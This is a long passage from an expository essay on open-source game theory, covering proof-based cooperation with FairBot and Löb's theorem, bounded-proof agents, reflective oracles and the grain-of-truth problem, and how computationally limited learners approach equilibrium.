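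Shared randomness lets the players imagine the same rounds. The commenter dranorter asked why players should have compatible ideas of logical time, and one answer is to give them a common device. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, describe two players who watch a simulation of their own meeting before they choose. A single simulation isn't enough to support cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have watched it know that they are real and that nobody will react to their moves, so they defect.

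But suppose the simulated players also watch a simulation, whose players watch another, and so on, and each attempt to start a simulation has a 1% chance of failing. Now no player can tell whether they are real. If both use a grim trigger, cooperating unless they have seen the other defect in some simulation, neither gains by defecting. Defecting benefits only a real player, and any player is far more likely to be simulated, in which case their defection would make the next players defect. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is equivalent to repeating the game forever, so the folk theorem applies again, along with its unpleasant equilibria. For example, the players could just as well enforce a rule that one of them must accept a defection whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

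### Cooperation by proof

A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do. Barasz and colleagues call the simplest such program *FairBot*. It searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with it, cooperates if there is one, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved. It is natural to expect them to defect, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and neither has an instruction to go first. When Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell put a version of the question to about 100 computer science students and academics, around 95% thought that the programs would defect.

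Let C be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If C is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, and so will cooperate itself. Peano arithmetic can prove this from their code, so it proves "if C is provable, then C". *Löb's theorem* states that whenever Peano arithmetic proves "if S is provable, then S", it also proves S. It therefore proves C, so both programs find the proofs they need and cooperate.

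The theorem seems to get something from nothing, but one can follow how it works in this case:

1. Write a sentence L that says, "If L is provable, then C." Arithmetic allows sentences that refer to themselves, by much the same trick that gives a program its own text.
2. Suppose L is provable. Then arithmetic can also prove that L is provable, since checking a proof is a routine calculation. Together with what L says, this gives a proof of C.
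3. If C is provable, the FairBots cooperate, so C is true. Hence if L is provable, C is true. But that is what L says, so this reasoning has just proved L.
4. Since L is provable, step 2 gives a proof of C.

The proof doesn't require either program to simulate the other, or the two programs to have the same text. FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate, and so will some that use different systems of axioms.

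FairBot does fall short of Binmore's standard in one respect, because it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues fix this with *PrudentBot*, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against an unconditional cooperator. The second proof needs an extra axiom, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because there is no proof that the defector cooperates, and Peano arithmetic can't show that no such proof exists unless it assumes its own consistency. Barasz and colleagues looked for a sense in which some program of this family was the best, but several natural definitions failed, much as Anderlini and Canning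 might have predicted.

### Proofs as rounds of a game

Demski's suggestion that programs like FairBot are in effect playing a repeated game can be made quite precise. Barasz and colleagues work out how these programs play by using a standard model of provability, which can be pictured as a series of rounds. In each round, "provable" means "true in every earlier round". Everything counts as provable in the first round, because no rounds come before it. FairBot therefore cooperates in the first round and keeps cooperating unless the opponent has defected in some earlier round, which is a grim trigger strategy. The move a program settles on is its real move, provided there is no limit on the length of its proofs.

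Two other programs are useful for comparison. The *contrarian* now defects if it proves that the opponent cooperates, and otherwise cooperates. The *trusting program* defects if it proves that the opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

| Programs | Round 1 | Round 2 | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot and FairBot** | Both cooperate | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| **FairBot and a constant defector** | FairBot cooperates, the other defects | Both defect | Both defect |
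| **Two trusting programs** | Both defect | Both defect | Both defect |
| **Two contrarians** | Both defect | Both cooperate | Both cooperate |
| **FairBot and a trusting program** | FairBot cooperates, the other defects | FairBot defects, the other cooperates | FairBot defects, the other cooperates |

Two trusting programs defect against each other, even though the trusting program sounds friendlier than FairBot because it gives its opponent the benefit of the doubt. Löb's theorem applies to them too, but here it produces a proof of defection. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each confirm a proof that predicted it, so the outcome depends on which kind of proof the programs act on. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy*, an online essay, concludes that one can't build a predictor for such games without telling it which self-fulfilling predictions to prefer.

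Both contrarians cooperate, but neither can prove that they will. If either found a proof that the other cooperates, it would defect, and by symmetry so would the other, which would make the proof wrong. So if the axioms are sound, no such proof exists and both cooperate. An outside observer who trusts the axioms can reach this conclusion. Diagonalisation here produces a true statement that the programs can't prove, whereas earlier it produced an endless loop.

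Self-fulfilling proofs can also harm a program that reasons about its own choices. In a one-player example from *Decision Theories*, a program gets $1 for choosing a and $10 for choosing b. It looks for a proof of what it would receive for each option, then takes the option with the higher proven payoff. Suppose it first proves that it will choose a. It can then prove "if I choose b, I get nothing", because an "if" statement with a false first half counts as true. It therefore chooses a, which makes the first proof correct. Slepnev showed, again with Löb's theorem, that another program's code could lead a program of this type to a harmful self-fulfilling proof. FairBot is less exposed because it acts only on proofs that the opponent cooperates, and it does no harm if such a proof is self-fulfilling.

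### Proofs of limited length

A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) therefore limits FairBot to proofs of at most k characters. It defects if it finds no such proof that its opponent cooperates. With a tiny k it can't prove anything, so two copies defect. Critch proves that two copies cooperate once k is large enough.

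Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that rules this out. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two FairBots with limit k cooperate". Suppose one can prove, for every k, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters. If f grows fast enough, one can also prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) uses a version in which f only has to grow faster than the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write k down. For the FairBots, f(k) is k, which grows much faster than its logarithm. So two FairBots with high enough limits find a proof and cooperate. The same holds for any two programs that cooperate whenever they find a suitably short proof that the other cooperates.

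The limit can still decide the outcome. Critch and colleagues consider a trusting program facing a constant defector. With a limit of 10 characters, it can't write out a proof that the opponent defects, so it cooperates and gets nothing. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects. Trying every string of characters in alphabetical order is also very slow, since the time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. A programmer can avoid this by having the program check a likely proof first. Two FairBots that start with the right proof will cooperate in a fraction of a second.

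Some simple pairings are hard to settle. In 2022 Critch and colleagues could only conjecture that when a FairBot with a high limit meets a trusting program with the same limit, FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates. The table gives the same outcome for programs without a limit, where the argument is short. FairBot would need to prove that the trusting program finds no proof, and the trusting program would need to prove the same about FairBot. Peano arithmetic can't prove that any statement is unprovable, because doing so would amount to proving its own consistency. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and the trusting program cooperates.

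With a limit, this argument no longer works. Arithmetic can prove that a statement has no proof of under k characters, at least by checking every candidate, so the outcome depends on whether there is a proof much shorter than that check. Critch and colleagues also considered a program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, so will my opponent". They could rule out one of the four possible outcomes when it meets a trusting program, but could not determine which of the other three occurs. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their results to carry over to programs with suitable limits, but Critch and colleagues were less sure that existing logic was enough to show this.

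These problems are awkward for supporters of the thesis. The programs are a few lines long, everyone can read them, and they are certain to finish, so a large enough computer could settle any particular case by running them. Yet specialists who had read both programs couldn't say what the programs would do. Their uncertainty was clearly logical, but calling it logical doesn't provide a way to remove it, or even a probability for each outcome.

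### Language models that read code

In practice, a program might rely on a good guess about the other's move. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use large language models as approximate interpreters of an opponent's code. Learning systems usually store their strategies as millions of numbers in a neural network, which another player can't usefully read, so Lin and colleagues have the strategies written as source code instead. A language model reads the opponent's program and writes one to play against it, then revises its program using the results of the games and tests of whether the code runs properly. The method did well in several coordination games and in a foraging task on a grid, where players have to coordinate their movements. Lin and colleagues credit Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, who presented related work at a 2025 conference,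 with first using language models this way.

A language model's guess about a program it has read but not run is much like the logical credence in the formula for an opponent's move. Such a guess may be useful for ordinary code, which people write to be understood, but it comes with no guarantee. A language model is itself a program, so if it gives definite answers, a contrarian that can run the same model on the same text can make them wrong.

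The method also avoids the loop by taking turns. At each step the model responds to a fixed program, so it never has to predict an opponent that is predicting it at the same time. The starting point can then determine the outcome, as in a stag hunt.

### How the programs stop

All these methods get an answer by cutting the regress short, and where they cut it affects the answer. Consider a variant of Oesterheld's program that *defects* with probability 0.1 and otherwise, like the original, copies its simulated opponent. Two copies of the variant always defect, just as two copies of the original always cooperate. If the original meets the variant, the outcome depends on which program happens to stop each chain of simulations, so the original cooperates with probability 10/19 and the variant with probability 9/19.

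Different ways of stopping can also fit together. If FairBot cooperates with Oesterheld's original program, then that program is certain to cooperate too, whether it stops at once or copies what it sees. So a proof that Oesterheld's program is certain to cooperate would make FairBot cooperate and thereby make itself true. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof, and both programs cooperate. (The original has to be patient, since simulating FairBot involves running its search for proofs.)

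The programmers then have to choose how their programs will stop, and they can't read each other's programs before submitting their own. Here is what the row player's program expects to get against the column player's when ε is 0.1:

| | Original | Variant | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Original** | 2 | 1.42 | 0.9 |
| **Variant** | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
| **Always defect** | 1.2 | 1 | 1 |

Copying gives programmers a reason to prefer cooperation. Even against the variant, which stops by defecting, the original does better than either alternative, so two variants aren't in equilibrium. Two constant defectors are in equilibrium, however. If the programmers choose between the original and constant defection, their payoffs are exactly a tenth of the totals that tit-for-tat and constant defection earn over ten rounds, so they face the same stag hunt, with the same threshold of 1/9. Although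 the programs can read each other's code, each programmer still needs a belief about which program the other will choose.

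## Whether players can hold consistent beliefs about each other's programs

Programs that simulate each other, or look for proofs about each other, need some rule to stop the regress. A *reflective oracle* is a single idealised device that replaces these rules. Any program can query it about how another program is likely to behave, even if the other program queries the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles in 2015 so that players could treat each other as ordinary parts of the world. Later work used them to build a very wide prior over programs that still contains its own best responses, which Nachbar's theorem seems at first to rule out.

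### What the oracle answers

In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. The best known is the halting oracle, which determines whether a given program ever finishes. A player with a halting oracle can predict any ordinary program, but the oracle wouldn't help two players who both have one predict each other, because a program that uses an oracle is not an ordinary program.

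A question to a reflective oracle consists of a program, its input, and a fraction p. The programs can toss coins, so each has some probability of showing heads, and the question is whether this probability is above p. For a program that is certain to show heads or tails in the end, the oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability is above p, it answers yes.
- If the probability is below p, it answers no.
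- If the probability is exactly p, it may give either answer, or pick one at random with any odds.

Each answer uses fresh randomness, so two programs that ask the same question can get different answers when the probability is exactly p.

A program can find the probability from yes-or-no answers. It can query 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Each query halves the remaining range, so ten queries leave a range less than a thousandth wide.

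The third rule deals with contrarian programs. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of showing heads is above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. Let r be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program shows heads with probability 1 − r. If r were below 1/2, heads would have probability above 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and r would be 1. If r were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no and r would be 0. The only consistent value is r = 1/2, at which the program shows heads exactly half the time and the oracle is therefore free to randomise.

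So every reflective oracle must answer this question with a fair coin toss. But if the program asked about 0.3 instead of 1/2, the same reasoning would give r = 0.7, and the program would show heads 30% of the time.

A conformist program makes the same query about itself but shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. Its probability of showing heads is r. This time r can be 1, 0 or 1/2, and nothing in the program's code favours any of these values. There are therefore many reflective oracles, and they differ on programs like this one.

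They can also disagree about programs that may never finish. Suppose a program shows heads with probability 0.5, shows tails with probability 0.2, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle picks a number from 0.5 to 0.8 and answers as if it were the probability of heads. In effect, it divides the missing 0.3 between heads and tails, which mathematicians call *completing* the program's probabilities. A game played by ordinary programs needs a separate rule for programs that never move, but here the oracle provides that rule.

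### Why such an oracle exists

An oracle can be described by a list that gives, for every possible question, the probability that the oracle answers yes. Once the list is fixed, consulting the oracle is like tossing a coin with a known bias, so every program has definite probabilities for its outputs. These probabilities determine which answers the three rules allow. The oracle is reflective if its list satisfies the rules for the output probabilities that result from that same list.

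Fallenstein and colleagues prove that at least one such list exists, using an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. The theorem wouldn't apply if the allowed answers jumped from one value to another. The required answer changes from no to yes as a program's probability of showing heads rises past p, but there is no jump because any probability of answering yes is allowed at exactly p. The consistent answer about the contrarian is one of these randomised answers.

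They also give a more elementary proof for a finite set of questions, provided the programs query the oracle only about those questions and only a limited number of times. The proof constructs a game in which, for each question, one player chooses yes or no. The payoff for yes is the probability that the program the question is about shows heads, and the payoff for no is p, so the player prefers yes exactly when the oracle should answer yes. The proof adds other players, with payoffs like those in matching pennies, to reproduce that player's odds each time a program queries the oracle. The contrarian makes one query, so its game needs three players. Every Nash equilibrium of the game gives a consistent set of answers, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists.

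*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an algorithm for finding an oracle, which the fixed-point proof does not. The algorithm goes through a list of all questions in stages. At stage k it considers only the first k questions, and only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It tests a set of answers by running the programs for k steps. If the answers pass, it refines them at the next stage, and if no refinement passes, it goes back and tries another set. Each stage has finitely many sets to try, so the algorithm revises each stage only finitely often, and every answer converges to the right value.

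This makes the oracle *computable in the limit*. A program can keep improving its estimate of an answer, and the estimate will end up as close to the truth as anyone could want, but in general nobody can tell when that has happened. (The prices of a logical inductor have the same drawback.)

A program can't use reflective oracles to decide reliably which other programs finish. Leike and colleagues prove this by contradiction. A program that could decide this could also work out which answers their algorithm eventually settles on. It could then calculate the oracle's answer about its own move, instead of asking for it, and do the opposite. The calculation would give the same result each time, so the program's move would be definite and no answer about it would be consistent.

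Some reflective oracles are not computable, even in the limit. If a program never halts, an oracle can complete its output in any way. Wyeth and colleagues point out that any probability distribution is therefore computable with some reflective oracle.

### From the oracle to Nash equilibrium

The players that Fallenstein and colleagues describe are very simple. Each is part of a larger program that represents the world, and each asks the oracle a single question. Assume that payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and consider a comparison program that outputs "heads" with probability

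(value of heads − value of tails + 1) / 2.

The player asks the oracle whether the comparison program returns 1 with probability above 1/2, which is true exactly when heads is worth more than tails. The player shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. To value heads, the comparison program runs the world with the player's move set to heads and everything else unchanged. The player doesn't need a list of the other players, because their programs run as part of the world. The calculation doesn't loop, because each of those programs makes its own oracle query and then stops.

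In matching pennies, let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second players show heads. For the first player, who wants to match, heads is worth s₂ and tails 1 − s₂, so the comparison program outputs "heads" with probability

(s₂ − (1 − s₂) + 1) / 2 = s₂.

The first player therefore shows heads if s₂ is above 1/2. The same calculation for the second player gives 1 − s₁, so the second player shows heads if s₁ is below 1/2. If s₁ were above 1/2, the second player would always show tails, so the first player would too, and s₁ would be 0, which is a contradiction. A value below 1/2 leads to a similar contradiction. So s₁ must be 1/2, which can happen only if the first player's two moves have equal value, and that requires s₂ to be 1/2 as well.

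Neither program contains an instruction to randomise. Each queries the oracle about which move is better, and when the moves are equally good, the oracle's random answer determines the choice. This solves an old difficulty with mixed strategies, which is that a player who is indifferent between heads and tails has no reason to choose them with the odds that keep the other player indifferent. Here, the requirement that the oracle's answers be consistent sets those odds.

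The result holds for any finite game with rational-number payoffs. A player with more than two moves can compare those moves in pairs. The players' probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle answers their questions by the three rules. Players who treat each other as part of the environment therefore play an equilibrium, although none of them has a concept of equilibrium.

The converse also holds. For every Nash equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that makes the players play it. In the stag hunt, the same two programs play a different equilibrium under each of three oracles. Both hunt stag under the first, and both hunt hare under the second. Under the third, each hunts stag with probability 3/4, which leaves the other indifferent between stag and hare.

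*Cooperative oracles introduction*, a post on the LessWrong forum, suggests choosing among the oracles. In its example, two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma each cooperate with exactly the probability that the other does, so any shared probability c is consistent. With the payoffs used earlier, each player's expected payoff is 2c + (1 − c) = 1 + c, so both would prefer an oracle that sets c to 1. The post therefore looks for oracles whose results are *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other consistent result would be better for one program and worse for none.

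If every program's preferences counted, a preference for Pareto optimal oracles would exclude nothing, because for each program that wants an outcome there is another that wants the opposite. The proposal therefore counts only the programs that a computation depends on. The post admits that its definition of dependence is clunky, and it leaves open what each player should regard as fair. However these issues are settled, the preference for Pareto optimal oracles is a principle for selecting equilibria, and claim (c) was supposed to make such a principle unnecessary.

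### A prior that contains its own best responses

So far the players have known which programs they face, or at least shared a world in which that has been settled. Learning about an unknown opponent is harder, because a prior that covers all ordinary programs can exclude the best responses to itself. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents* describes this problem for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learner. AIXI considers every program that could be its environment, but no program can compute AIXI, so AIXI can't accurately model a game against another AIXI. A second paper from 2015, by Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, defines a version of AIXI that consults a reflective oracle and considers all environments that also do so, which can contain learners as powerful as this version.

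Leike and colleagues used this idea to solve the *grain of truth problem*, which is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to priors over the same class. Their class consists of every strategy that a program can play with access to one fixed reflective oracle, which fills in any missing probabilities. The class includes every strategy that ordinary programs can play.

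To forecast an opponent from this class, a player needs a mixture of all the class's strategies, weighted by the prior. For the player to remain in the class, a program with the oracle must be able to compute the mixture's forecasts. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) explains why this is impossible with ordinary oracles, which always give definite answers. The best predictor for programs that use such an oracle can't be computed with that oracle. A stronger oracle can compute it, but also adds more programs to predict, and the best predictor for those needs a still stronger oracle. With a reflective oracle, the same oracle is enough to compute the predictor.

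Wyeth and colleagues show how to construct the mixture. To forecast the next move, a program has to divide by the weighted total for the moves so far, which is a problem because it can approximate a simplicity prior only from below. The program therefore queries the oracle about its own completed forecasts for the earlier moves and divides by those instead. It obtains its own source code by quining and never runs itself, so there is no loop.

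The resulting mixture belongs to the class and *dominates* every strategy in it. If a strategy has a weight of 1/1,000, the mixture gives any sequence of moves at least 1/1,000 of the probability that the strategy gives it. This property makes a grain of truth useful because it lets the player learn to predict the opponent.

A program with the oracle can also play a best response to these beliefs. It can estimate the value of each move to any precision if payoffs in the distant future count for little. It can't confirm from estimates alone that two moves are exactly equal in value, so it chooses by asking the oracle the same kind of question as in a game played once. So the player's beliefs and best responses both stay within the class.

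Kusum adds that the mixture can learn the predictable part of an opponent's strategy. Suppose the opponent chooses heads or tails in odd rounds by a method that no program can predict, then repeats the choice in the following even round. The player can still learn to win the even rounds. To prove this, Kusum considers a hypothesis that predicts a repeat in even rounds and uses the mixture's own forecasts in odd ones. Programs in the class can consult those forecasts, so the class includes this hypothesis, and the mixture can't do much worse than the hypothesis in the long run. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had shown that Solomonoff's original method can fail to learn this simple pattern.

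### Players who know the game

Leike and two colleagues wrote in 2016 that, with their solution to the grain of truth problem, Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about learning to play an equilibrium applied immediately. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, later found that it contained neither a proof of this nor an explicit construction of the required class of strategies. They also found that one of its conditions, that players must know the others to be Bayesian, was unnecessary.

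The completed result covers players who repeat a game forever, know their own payoffs and see every move. Each uses a dominating mixture as its belief about the others and plays a best response to it. For any small margin ε, with probability 1, play from some point on closely resembles an equilibrium in which no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies. For example, if the players of matching pennies care almost entirely about the current round, each will end up showing heads about half the time, in an order the other can't predict.

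For Wyeth and colleagues, players reach equilibrium only as they learn about each other, so a sensible player needn't play an equilibrium strategy from the start. If an opponent in rock-paper-scissors has usually chosen rock in similar games before, for example, a player may well prefer paper to choosing randomly among the three moves with equal probability.

### Players who don't know the game

Best responses are less reliable when players don't know which game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players who repeat matching pennies without knowing the rules, or even that there is another player. The first repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, and the second always shows heads, so they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds respectively. Either could win every round by predicting the other, but each starts with a prior on which departing from its pattern would very probably mean receiving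 nothing forever after. Given these priors, staying with the pattern is a best response for both. The priors contain a grain of truth, but neither player ever departs from its pattern, so neither learns that the penalty isn't real.

*Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933, forces players to experiment. A player draws one hypothesis about the world at random, according to its current credences, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The player will sometimes act on hypotheses it thinks unlikely, and so gets to test them.

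Leike and colleagues show that if all the players use this method, the probability that any given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds for every game that a program can run, including games that never repeat. The players' strategies are also computable in the limit. The proofs are in Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and Wyeth and colleagues give more complete versions of several of them.

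The guarantee still allows players to be badly wrong about how others would react to moves that nobody makes, as Kalai and Lehrer's can be. Wyeth and colleagues also need the prior probabilities to add up to exactly 1, since otherwise a player drawing a hypothesis might get none. The usual simplicity priors don't meet this condition. A player who acts on a randomly drawn hypothesis isn't always making the best response to its overall beliefs. This is a difficulty for claim (c), because the players in the most general result reach equilibrium partly by departing from those best responses.

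### How the class avoids the impossibility results

Nachbar's theorem does not apply to the class of strategies built from a reflective oracle, because that class violates purity. Purity requires the class to contain, for every randomising strategy in it, a deterministic strategy that makes only moves the randomising one might well make.

Wyeth and colleagues give a strategy with no such counterpart. It numbers all the programs that can consult the oracle. In round n, it asks the oracle whether program n is more likely than not to show heads, then does the opposite. If program n never randomises, this strategy is certain to make the other move in round n. So every definite strategy in the class makes at least one move that this one has no chance of making.

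This protects the player from the evil twin because, when the player's two moves are equally good, the oracle chooses between them, and the twin's copy of the player's program gets a fresh answer. If the oracle answers with even odds, the twin wins only half the time, which is no worse for the player than the equilibrium. Nachbar's proof dealt with randomising players by pointing to a deterministic strategy that is just as good. Such a strategy still exists, but a program with the oracle typically can't play it.

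Foster and Young's result relies on payoffs that vary continuously, so it doesn't apply here, where the strategies and payoffs all come from programs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can help produce the exact ties players need to randomise. In the earlier example, a tie required a forecast of exactly 98/201. A forecast from the mixture averages over all programs, including some that never finish. The oracle's answers determine how those are completed, which leaves some room to bring the average to exactly the right value.

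This is a legitimate way to avoid the theorem, but it doesn't show that Foster and Young were wrong about the players they described. Someone who thinks people's payoffs vary continuously has no reason to expect the ties that the oracle produces.

### One oracle for everyone

These results show that players can hold wide and consistent beliefs about each other's programs. They support claim (b) well and remove one of the main objections to the reduction thesis. A player's uncertainty about the opponent consists of a prior over programs and a forecast for each program, and the two are consistent even when the opponent reasons in the same way.

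They say less about *logical* uncertainty, because the oracle has already removed most of it. A player who asks enough questions can find any program's completed probabilities as precisely as it likes, without doing the calculation. The player still doesn't know which program the opponent is running or how the chance element in the oracle's answers will turn out. Claim (a) still holds if those answers count as inputs to the program, as coin tosses do. But for a program like the conformist, the code and the three rules together don't determine a probability for the move, so predicting it also requires knowing which oracle the program consults.

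All the players must consult the same reflective oracle. Suppose two stag hunters use different oracles, one that has both hunters choosing stag and another that has both choosing hare. The hunter with the first oracle goes after the stag alone and gets nothing. That oracle is right about programs that consult it, but the other hunter consults a different one. In a single game of matching pennies, different oracles would do no harm, because there is only one equilibrium and every reflective oracle has to produce it. A shared oracle is therefore needed most in games with several equilibria.

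For that reason, the results do little to establish claim (c). The players need no theory of equilibrium because the oracle has already solved the equilibrium problem for them. In the proof that turns questions into players, it does so literally. Players in the repeated games still have to learn which strategies they face, but they start with a shared oracle that has already settled every question about how programs respond to each other.

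Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and write that "it is hard to see how" anyone could justify it. But they find it plausible that people model each other as having roughly equal computing power, and they note that real players must stop reasoning about each other at some point. Reflective oracles are one possible model of where they stop. A shared oracle seems most natural to them when an agent predicts itself. More speculatively, they suggest it might also describe members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

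*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) objects to a different feature, which is that the oracle can complete unfinished programs in any way. This lets programs that never output anything contribute arbitrary amounts to a player's forecasts. The paper proposes an oracle that answers questions about a single mixture of programs and leaves unfinished computations out of that mixture. The programs in the mixture can consult the same oracle, so players can still predict each other consistently.

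This has two drawbacks, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge. A player can consult the oracle only a limited number of times before each action, so it can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. All the players must also have the same prior, whereas reflective oracles allow different priors. In a stag hunt, two players with the same prior are already largely coordinated.

To arrive at a shared oracle independently by running the algorithm of Leike and colleagues, players would have to number the questions in the same way and try the possible answers in the same order. Players with simplicity priors would similarly need to choose the same programming language. Players running the algorithm would also have to act before knowing whether an answer had settled, so two hunters who stopped at different stages could get different answers about whether to hunt the stag.

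## What bounded learners end up playing

Real programs can't consult a reflective oracle. They have limited time to predict the other players and learn about them mostly by playing. It isn't obvious that such programs will play a Nash equilibrium, and how their play departs from one depends on what they can compute and how they learn.

### A sequence the opponent can't compute

In matching pennies, remote digits of pi are as good as coin tosses against a player who can't compute them. *Complexity and Mixed Strategy Equilibria* (Hu 2008) studies what happens when both players have to rely on such sequences. They repeat the game forever, care about their average payoff and cannot randomize. Each must choose its strategy from the set of functions it can compute.

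If both players can compute the same set of strategies, there is no equilibrium. Each can compute the other's strategy and so has a reply that wins every round. In an equilibrium both would have to average 1, but a round pays out only 1 in total. If the first player can compute everything the second can and more, it has a winning reply to any strategy of the second. *Unpredictability of complex (pure) strategies* (Hu, 2014) shows that when the gap in power is wide enough, there is an equilibrium in which the stronger player exploits the weaker one completely, winning 1 a round.

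If each player can compute a sequence that the other can't compress, playing these sequences is an equilibrium, and each player averages the familiar payoff of 1/2 even though both strategies are deterministic. A sequence is incompressible for a player if no method the player can compute describes its opening stretches in noticeably fewer symbols than they contain.

An equilibrium sequence doesn't have to look random. Hu describes one in which the number of heads never falls below the number of tails. A statistician would reject it as a series of fair tosses, but the opponent can't profit from the flaw because it can't compute a rule for picking out rounds in which heads come up more than half the time in the long run.

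Hu's players are unrealistic because each can compute everything an ordinary computer can, and so each needs a sequence that no ordinary computer could produce. Hubáček, Naor and Ullman (2015), in *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?*, consider players with a few truly random bits and limited computing time. A player might toss a coin 128 times and feed the results into a *pseudorandom generator*, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long sequence that looks random to any fast program.

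An opponent with unlimited time could easily beat this. It could list all 2¹²⁸ seeds, work out what each would play next, and guess the most common move. Each wrong guess would rule out at least half of the remaining seeds, so the opponent would guess wrong at most 128 times, even in a million rounds. Budinich and Fortnow showed that repeated matching pennies has no approximate equilibrium if players with unlimited time have far fewer random bits than rounds. Hubáček and colleagues extend this to every two-player zero-sum game in which equilibrium requires randomising.

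An opponent with limited time can't try all 2¹²⁸ seeds, but there might be a shortcut. Pseudorandom generators exist if and only if *one-way functions* do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Whether any exist was a major open problem in cryptography when Hubáček and colleagues wrote. If there are none, a fast program can always work out enough about a short seed to gain a real advantage. So whether players with a few random bits can reach an equilibrium in matching pennies depends on whether one-way functions exist.

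The same idea may explain how people play. Professional tennis players vary the side they serve to, but they switch sides too often for the choices to be independent. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, suggest that this could still be an equilibrium, because randomising better would distract the server and spotting the pattern would distract the receiver.

These results support claim (c), that players need no separate theory of equilibrium, fairly well. The payoffs of the mixed equilibrium come from what each player can't compute, and a prior over programs can cover whether an opponent is fast enough to predict a sequence. The support is weaker for players of equal computing power. In Hu's game, each of them can work out the other's strategy, and no pair of strategies is stable.

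### Hypotheses that make promises

Logical induction gives a player probabilities but no way to choose between options. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) provides a theory of choice for learners who aren't logically omniscient. In each round, the learner picks one option from a finite set and gets a reward between 0 and 1. It tries to do well only in the current round, and the theory never refers to the rewards the other options would have given.

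The learner has a collection of *hypotheses*, which could be all the programs that run within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis outputs a recommended option and a predicted reward for taking it. The learner makes its own choice and estimates the reward itself. It is rational under the theory if it meets two conditions.

First, the learner's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run, though they may be too high in some rounds. A learner could satisfy this by always estimating zero, so the condition is weak by itself.

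The second condition concerns any hypothesis that keeps promising more reward than the learner's own estimate. The learner must test the hypothesis repeatedly by doing what it recommends, and record the total reward from those tests minus the total promised. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if this difference falls without limit. So a hypothesis that promises more than the learner expects, and yields that reward when tested, will eventually raise the learner's estimate. The first condition then requires the learner to earn what it now expects.

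Oesterheld and colleagues build such a learner by running an auction in every round:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all the money it has if that is less.
2. The learner follows the highest bidder's recommendation and takes the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives whatever reward the learner gets.
4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance.

Suppose the best option always pays 0.5. A hypothesis that recommends it and promises 0.9 loses 0.4 each time it wins with a bid of 0.9, and soon can't afford to bid even 0.5. One that promises 0.5 breaks even and can keep winning. The allowances occasionally give the first hypothesis another chance, in case its losses were bad luck.

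Each hypothesis must receive a large allowance over time, but the total paid to all of them must stay small compared with the number of rounds. One scheme gives hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Every hypothesis then receives an unlimited amount over endless rounds, yet the total paid to all of them in the first million rounds is less than 24. Since hypotheses can't spend money they don't have, the learner's estimates over those rounds can exceed its rewards by at most 24 in total, or 0.000024 a round on average.

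A learner gives up more to test advice about actions than to test a forecast, because it has to follow the advice. A logical inductor can test an unproven trader by letting it bet a few cents, which hardly moves the inductor's prices. In an interview with Filan (2023), Oesterheld gives the example of advice to exercise more. Someone who ignores it never finds out whether it was right. So the learner has to keep trying terrible ideas forever, though ever more rarely. The auction is fast, however. Finding the highest bid takes little longer than running the hypotheses, whereas a logical inductor has to search for prices that balance all its traders' orders.

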